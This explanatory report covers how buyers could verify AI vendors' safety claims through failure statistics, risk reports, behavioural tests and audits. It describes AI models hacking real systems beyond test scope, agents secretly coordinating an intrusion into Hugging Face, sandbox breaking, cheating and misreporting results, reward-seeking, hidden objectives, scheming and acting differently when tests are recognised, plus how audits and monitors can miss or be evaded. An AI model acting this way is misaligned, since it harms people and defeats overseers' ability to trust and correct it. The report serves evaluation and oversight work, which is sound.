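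Engineers also cannot reach such a figure by debugging. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers fix the frequent faults early, and the rare ones remain. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester would restart the count of failure-free hours after every repair. By that standard, an AI vendor would restart its count with every new model.

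A vendor might answer that its model does more work in a day than an aircraft computer does in its lifetime. That helps with common failures, because 3 million clean requests put the failure rate below one in a million. But a service with a billion requests a day could meet that limit and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. It is then uncertain whether the test setup and the method for recognising a failure can be trusted. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set any fixed limit on what engineers can show, which depends on the system and the evidence. Someone who wants to claim a very low risk therefore needs other evidence, and people have suggested several kinds.

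### Near-misses

Near-misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide data sooner. The yearly risk of catastrophe is roughly the number of near-misses a year multiplied by the chance that a near-miss becomes one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes similar calculations for reactors, using a model of the plant to estimate how close each serious malfunction came to damaging the core.

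AI vendors now have near-misses to report. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. That is not the rate in ordinary use, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

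These incidents give some idea of how often near-misses occur under test conditions, but they don't show how often a break-in would become a catastrophe. None of them did, so the upper bound on that rate is again 3/*n*, with a small *n*.

An outsider also has to trust the vendor to look for near-misses everywhere and report what it finds. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which was found only after staff gathered more transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A later search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A short list of near-misses may result from a safe model or a poor search, so this evidence is more useful for raising an estimate of risk than for lowering it. A coalition that penalised vendors for each reported incident would probably get fewer reports.

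### Adding up the parts

Nuclear engineers have seen very few meltdowns, so they calculate the risk from the failures that could lead to one. They estimate how often a pipe breaks and how often the emergency pump then fails to start, and multiply the probabilities along each path to a meltdown. Pumps fail often enough for engineers to measure the failure rate.

Suppose an AI vendor's model attempts serious sabotage once in 100 years, an automatic monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, and a human reviewer also misses 1 in 100. If the two checks fail independently, sabotage succeeds once in a million years. If the same tricks fool both, so that the reviewer misses half of what the monitor missed, it succeeds once in 20,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program as backups for each other. Reliability improved much less than it would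 have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that defeats one version tends to be hard for the others.

Anthropic built its August 2026 *Risk Report* along these lines. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how Anthropic divides the main risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. Anthropic treats the risk from each as the product of its probability, the harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. But it grades these factors as "low" or "somewhat low" rather than giving numbers, so the product can't be calculated.

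Many of the grades also depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. He also objects to basing the analysis on a list of eight routes to catastrophe, because catastrophe could come by a route that nobody thought of.

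Outsiders have to trust that the list is complete and that the safeguards are running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article in The Next Web, reports from the same document that the filters were off for eleven months. A calculation that assumed the filters were working would have been wrong for all of those chats. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after the security incidents, Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence when it needed several.

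Some of the parts, such as a monitor, are still worth measuring. An evaluator can feed the monitor a few thousand staged sabotage attempts and count how many it misses. This gives the monitor's failure rate on those attempts, but not on attempts that a more capable model might invent.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The customer lets the supplier decide how to build the system, but the supplier has to justify the claim that it is safe. Britain's Ministry of Defence buys some of its software this way.

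*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt at a safety case for its model Claude Opus 4. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. The resulting 60-page report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. One was that the model might pursue bad goals without stating them in its written reasoning, where Anthropic would look for them.

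A reviewer can also reject a safety argument. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 account of the risks from automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the rating of "very low" (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR would have had much less to dispute if Anthropic had given only a number.

Buyers who read such a review still depend on evidence they can't see. METR drew on confidential material for the 2025 review and could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Combining several kinds of evidence also adds less than one might hope. According to Littlewood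 and Strigini, a good development process followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

### Asking experts

A coalition could instead ask experts to estimate the probability of catastrophe. In the more careful methods, experts first answer questions with known answers, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight. This at least uses what people know about how the models work, which a count of clean years leaves out.

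Nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, and insurers, who normally price rare losses from past claims, have no such claims to use. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion did little to narrow this eightfold gap. A vendor could therefore pass or fail depending on which group the coalition asked, and the coalition would have to assume that skill at forecasting questions whose answers can be checked carries over to this one.

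### How vendors state the risk

Anthropic states its ratings in words. The summary of its February 2026 *Risk Report* has four:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by its own models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

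Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that these reports "quantify risk", but the summary gives no probability for any of the ratings. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", and it kept the new rating in the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the security incidents. The estimated risk rose tenfold if "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" meant 1 in 1,000, but it only doubled if they meant 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. A coalition with a limit of 1 in 1,000 couldn't tell from the ratings whether the risk was within that limit before or after the change.

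Vendors do commit to thresholds, but these concern a model's capabilities or the severity of harm rather than the probability of catastrophe. The research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied the required safeguards to what a model could do, and that the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. One of Anthropic's current thresholds is AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one. The company conceded in February that deciding a model had not reached an earlier threshold of this kind took judgements "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's framework of April 2025 defined severe harm in numbers (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but gave no number for its probability.

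xAI's framework of August 2025 came closest to something a buyer could check. It required the company's models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about making biological weapons. An evaluator with access to the model and the questions can count the answers, but the count does not give the probability of a catastrophe.

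## Why test results do not establish that a model is aligned

A coalition could also set a limit on how often a model misbehaves in tests, a rate that vendors already publish. In November 2026 Anthropic tested its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). An evaluator could repeat the test, and an arbitrator could read the result. But the rate measures only what the model did in the test, and a buyer would have to make several further assumptions to conclude that the model is aligned.

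### How a behavioural test works

The evaluator first writes a scenario in which the model could gain something by misbehaving. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses one called Broken Promises Coding. The model gets a programming task and must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It can then keep the promise and admit it could not finish, or break the promise and complete the task.

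The evaluator runs the scenario many times, because the same model can respond differently each time, and keeps a transcript of every run. A grader then checks each transcript for misbehaviour. This is simple here, because the model either used the tool or didn't. When the misbehaviour is harder to define, such as misleading a user, the grader is often another AI model. If the grader finds misbehaviour in 9 of 300 runs, the evaluator reports a rate of 3 per cent. Sampling error alone gives this estimate a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent.

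Graders also miss cases. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted cheating in its tests, it checked its automated monitor against examples that staff had found by hand, but it still describes the resulting rates as lower bounds. If a grader misses one case in four, a reported rate of 3 per cent means a true rate of 4 per cent.

Human readers can make the same mistake. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes reading transcripts in which a grader had marked Claude Fable 5.2, the general-release version of Mythos 5.2, as cheating. The model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. On closer reading, the numbers the model reported did not match those in its code.

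Even if the grading is perfect, a buyer who infers alignment from a low rate of bad behavior assumes that the model would act the same way outside the test and that it behaved well for the right reason. The buyer also assumes that the evaluator tested the right version in the right situations, and that the score measures alignment and not some other quality. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that many of these assumptions cannot currently be well justified.

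### When the model recognises the test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that someone is testing it. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model with this awareness and the ability to deceive could appear harmless in a test and act differently in use.

Early 2025 models were rarely aware that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate of awareness at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent for some later experimental models. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it. A year later, AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

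A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic has tried to count the cases in which this awareness made a difference. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

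Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes what the model does. A buyer therefore doesn't know how much to adjust the 3.1 per cent for this awareness, or even whether to raise or lower it.

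A small experiment by peralice suggests how much telling a model about a test can change its behaviour. It ran Claude models in an environment where they tend to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 per cent of runs to 7 per cent, but made little difference to the older Fable 5.1 (57 per cent without it and 53 per cent with it). The 34 per cent may understate how often Fable 5.2 would cheat in ordinary use, since the model could have suspected a test in some of those runs too. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

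Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In the AISI test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in simulated copies and found that the model's reasons for this conclusion were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

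Newer models did better in this investigation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the investigators, Anthropic and AISI, disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models recognizing that they were being tested. A coalition that sees only the rates cannot tell which explanation is right.

An evaluator may also conclude that a test is uninformative. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* recounts that Apollo Research saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. A vendor could meet a condition that requires outside testing even if the testers thought the results told them little.

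### Training towards the grader

Evaluation awareness would matter less if models behaved well for the right reasons, but training may give them other reasons. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The vendor hopes the model learns to do what its developers intend, but it could instead learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, an aligned model and a reward-seeking one act identically, so counting how often they behave well cannot tell them apart.

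Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated what a grader rewards from what a company's leadership wants by changing a model's beliefs about both. They made two copies of the model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. They avoided putting this information in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised it as a test.

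Both copies then went through Broken Promises Coding. If *R* is the share of runs in which a copy breaks its promise, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants completion) − *R*(grader wants honesty).

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both parties, negative for one that follows the leadership, and positive for one that follows the grader.

The researchers applied this to versions saved at different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

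| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader wants completion | Broken promises if the grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's good behaviour depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward. With a grader that rewarded honesty, broken promises fell from 24 to 9 per cent over training. But late in training, the model still broke its promise in 87 per cent of runs when it believed that the grader wanted the task done. An evaluator who saw only the results with the first grader would conclude that training had improved the model. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

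The researchers checked their method on three models, each trained to please a known party, either the grader, the users or the company's leadership. The method generally identified the right party, but on three of four tests it found that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak training of that model. Their explanation is plausible, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method detects loyalty to users.

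They also ran 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as a preference for single or double quotation marks. On average, the late o3 version followed the grader more than the early one did, while behavior in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

None of these versions was the o3 that customers used, and safety training might have changed the result. But safety training often relies on graders too. If a reward-seeking model misbehaves and the vendor trains it not to, the model may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that kind of situation. Its next test score would improve whether or not it had stopped seeking reward.

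### What a test of the final version leaves out

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over several days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the intrusion on an unauthorised shared message board. OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

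Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Vendors may use a model internally long before they sell access to it. One of the four break-ins by Claude models during security tests also involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January 2026, and Anthropic identified it only in August.

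A condition on catastrophic risk needs to cover earlier versions of the model as well as the finished product, because an unreleased model can harm people who never bought anything from the vendor. A condition on the reliability of a service can reasonably leave those versions out, since the coalition is buying only the finished product. Whether an unreleased model causes harm may also depend on the vendor's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model, and testing the model does not check those controls.

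Earlier versions of a model can also provide evidence that the final version lacks. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) considers scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model can escape detection if it misbehaves only under weak oversight and if nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Signs of scheming might appear partway through training but disappear by the end.

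A vendor can unintentionally train a model to pass tests without making it aligned. Staff who notice a worrying behaviour during training may add data to correct it, then do the same for the next problem. Each repair may be sensible, but after enough of them the vendor has selected a model for showing no warning signs, and that model could still be misaligned. The final test result doesn't show how many repairs were made.

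Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training. It also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in the answer. But its argument requires only the possibility that earlier versions of a model contain evidence that the final one lacks, not that scheming is common.

The limits of final tests are clearer when one lists what a vendor would need to know. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its developers' control:

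- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Developers would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

A behavioural test supports the second claim. The others require training records, internal logs and research into whether the model's written reasoning can be trusted. This is one reason some people propose placing evaluators inside the companies.

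Even when testing the final version, an evaluator can try only some of the situations the model will encounter. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all other earlier Claude models. In the investigations of the AISI incident, it was the most aggressive model tested. Both results can be correct because the tests covered different situations, but a coalition that relied on Anthropic's tests would have predicted poorly how the model would act in the investigations.

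A test result for one model is also weak evidence about the next. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a reason the organization ranks evaluations second, behind research into how scheming might arise in future systems.

### What a safety score measures

A rising safety score may mean only that the model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Safetywashing*, using dozens of language models. They first combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into a single capability score, using principal component analysis to find the weighting that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

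Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. TruthfulQA, for example, asks questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. A model that knows more facts will tend to score higher, whether or not it is inclined to be honest. Scores on other benchmarks, such as those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not improve with capability in this way. The paper's title refers to the risk that companies will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

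A benchmark with a close match can still be useful, since someone who uses a model for medical information is safer if it knows more medicine. But the vendor would have made that improvement anyway to sell its product, so a condition that requires a higher score on such a benchmark adds little.

Later benchmarks have tried to separate honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked models neutral questions to establish what they believed, then pressured them to say something else and counted how often they contradicted those beliefs. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A coalition that wants to assess honesty should therefore ask for this kind of test rather than a test of factual knowledge.

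Evaluation awareness has since created another link between capability and safety scores. A more capable model is better at recognising a test, so its score may improve even on a benchmark that does not reward knowledge. A benchmark whose scores had a low correlation with capability in 2024 may therefore have this problem now.

### Why a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one

Behavioural tests do find problems. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to behave this way. AISI cautioned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have recognised them. Vendors can use findings like these to decide which version needs more work, and buyers can use them to decide which to avoid.

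Comparisons between model versions are less reliable when one version is more aware than the other that it is being tested. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 when the prompt did not mention a benchmark, and 7.6 times as often when it did. The newer model cheated less in both cases, but the size of the improvement depended mostly on whether the prompt included one line mentioning a benchmark.

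How much a result should change a buyer's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is for a misaligned model and for an aligned one:

odds of misalignment after the test = odds before × *P*(result | misaligned) / *P*(result | aligned).

Suppose that a buyer begins by thinking a model equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned model passes a certain test 98 per cent of the time. A misaligned one passes 80 per cent of the time, because it often recognises the test or has nothing to gain in that scenario. The two possible results then have very different effects:

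| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.80 / 0.98 = 0.82 | 45% |
| Fail | 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 | 91% |

The pass lowers the probability by only 5 points, while the failure raises it by 41. Similarly, Anthropic raised its risk rating after the security-test incidents.

More tests help only if their results are independent. Passing ten independent tests of this quality would lower the probability of misalignment to about 12 per cent. But if a model that recognises one test recognises them all, the probability stays near 45 per cent however many it passes.

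The asymmetry depends on how often aligned models fail the test. If they failed 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because they misunderstood the instructions, the likelihood ratio for a failure would drop from 10 to 2. Evaluators can partly deal with this by reading the transcript of a failed run to see whether the model misunderstood, but they have much less to investigate after a pass.

A pass can also be strong evidence when the test looks for a gross failure. If a badly misaligned model would fail the test 95 per cent of the time, a pass reduces the probability of such misalignment from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent. A coalition can therefore reasonably refuse a model that fails an agreed test, and treat a pass as ruling out the crudest problems. It would need other evidence before treating the model as aligned.

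## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

A vendor will not let its customers search its training records or question its engineers, because what they learned could help competitors or attackers. A buyer coalition therefore has to rely on outside evaluators and can demand only evidence that the vendor lets those evaluators see and publish.

Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as ordinary users. A few had earlier or deeper access, usually under confidential contracts, and vendors could influence when they tested, what they tested and what they published. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies.

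### How much difference access makes

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever automated graders would rate highly, even where the graders were wrong. They therefore knew the model's objective in advance. They invented 52 flaws in the graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and put documents describing the flaws into the training data. They also trained the model to conceal its objective.

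Four teams who knew none of this then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. Three of the teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the training documents, wrote prompts meant to provoke odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read the answers, and it did not find the objective.

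One team's failure is weak evidence. The training documents also described the flaws explicitly. A vendor that accidentally gives a model a bad objective leaves no such description, so an evaluator with the same access to a real model would have a harder time finding the flaws. Still, a coalition that requires "outside testing" without specifying access to weights or training data may get the kind of test that the fourth team ran.

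Some systems can't be tested from outside at all. A customer testing the public product, for example, would never encounter the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. In March 2026 a METR staff member finished three weeks of attacks on some of these systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had also found new vulnerabilities.

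### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how much an audit establishes. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, including the model's written reasoning, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Feasible already |
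| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, weights and training data; any system, process or decision the auditor asks about | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all the computing hardware; facilities and staff at short notice | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

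An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between a vendor's policies and its documents. It might conclude that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It would miss capabilities that take skill to draw out, models the vendor did not mention, and staff who ignore the documents. The auditors largely rely on the vendor's account of what they can't see.

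At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the vendor's tests, compare its release checklists with what staff say happened, and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. They can detect negligence, cherry-picked results and basic security failures. They might report, for example, that they reproduced the vendor's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. A coalition that required specific tests before each release would want a finding much like this.

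An AAL-2 audit can still miss problems in anything the auditors did not sample. Suppose a vendor made 200 release decisions in a year and skipped its procedure in five of them. An auditor who examines 20 decisions at random has a 59 per cent chance of seeing none of the five. If the vendor picks the 20, it can leave out all five.

Auditors at both levels assume that the company is not deceiving them. They can find mistakes but are unlikely to find fraud. Brundage and colleagues list long-running concealment and undisclosed training runs among the things an AAL-2 audit cannot detect. A factory that kept a second set of payroll books for inspectors could pass this kind of audit.

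AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. Auditors would watch training and deployment continuously and account for the vendor's computing power. Because a large secret training run would leave a gap in the total, they could conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. They could still be fooled if someone tampered with the monitoring equipment or several parties colluded. Even with this much access, auditors could not verify the claim "your model is aligned", because the best available alignment methods would still have unknown weaknesses.

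AAL-4 would hold up against a well-funded company determined to cheat. Auditors could use cryptographic logs and checks on the chips themselves to confirm, for example, that a vendor had kept to agreed limits on training a model for dangerous capabilities. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs. The remaining risks are evasion techniques that nobody has thought of and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China.

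They called AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. A coalition that writes a condition today should therefore expect an audit that assumes the vendor is honest. Such an audit is a reasonable way to catch carelessness, but a poor way to catch a vendor that could lose a large contract over a problem it can hide.

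### Audits that are right about the wrong thing

An auditor can be correct about everything it examined and still mislead buyers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens.

A vendor runs many systems, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit of the safest one could miss much greater risks in the others. For example, Anthropic's contractor chats had no bioweapon filters for eleven months, but an audit of the filters on its public service would have found nothing wrong.

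The audited system may also change afterwards. It behaves differently if the vendor gives the model a new tool, loosens a filter or sends some users' requests to a cheaper model at busy times. The vendor can make any of these changes without releasing a new model or announcing the change. An auditor who tested a trial configuration may never have examined the one customers use.

Testing a model alone can give the wrong answer about whether the service built on it is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out when software breaks the job into dozens of harmless-looking steps. Good controls can also keep the risk low when a model has worrying tendencies.

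The last error is to treat a secure interface as evidence that the model weights are secure. A vendor may protect its public interface with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring while leaving the storage of its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the vendor's safeguards, and even an accurate audit of the interface would not reveal that risk.

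For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole, and they want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. They suggest examining what changes slowly, such as management, at regular intervals, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring the behaviour of live systems automatically. A coalition that can't get all of this should at least make the auditor state which systems and configurations a finding covers.

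### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports is the longest public record of an evaluator using confidential evidence. In the first review, published in October 2025, METR checked an argument that Anthropic had already written rather than investigating the company freely.

METR received the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's teams, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. It interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that METR's judgement depended on. It also asked whether any employee had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report or the documents behind it.

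Anthropic removed some passages from the public version, mostly technical details of how it filters data and trains models, and marked each gap. METR could compare the full and public versions and comment on the difference. METR judged the redactions reasonable and found that only those about differences between models mattered to its assessment. Anthropic added a note, at METR's suggestion, saying that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, but it did not publish the estimate. An early draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with some of them before publication.

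Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

The next two reviews also led Anthropic to revise its documents. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the February sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed the revised version that Anthropic produced. The other review was the one on the risks of automated research, which found too little support for a "very low" rating. METR (2026) published both its original verdict and an updated one that took account of planned changes. For the original, METR had answers to more than two dozen questions and had seen five passages missing from the public report. METR's access to that evidence improved the report for buyers who never saw it.

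By the second half of 2026, the confidential evidence mattered more. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

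In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could say this after seeing the figures, while someone with only the public report could only have suspected it.

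### One method for four companies

METR also ran an exercise of its own design, which it reported in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models between 16 February and 16 March, including the models' raw chains of thought (their written reasoning before anyone summarises or filters it). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also supplied specific non-public information, such as how they used the models internally.

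METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states in the published report that, except where it notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions.

This design gives a coalition that buys from several vendors an advantage over a review of one vendor's report, because METR chose the subject and put it to all four companies. A vendor that writes its own argument also decides which risks to cover. But the exercise was short and would not have covered a model that a company began using in late March.

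### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to that of an employee. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving evaluators this access and proposed that every frontier company do the same. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee level" access on 12 September.

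Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. As described, the pledge does not specify how much those partners may see, so a vendor could plausibly claim to have kept it after a few weeks of ordinary testing.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

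The first large product of this access was a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and use of AI. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

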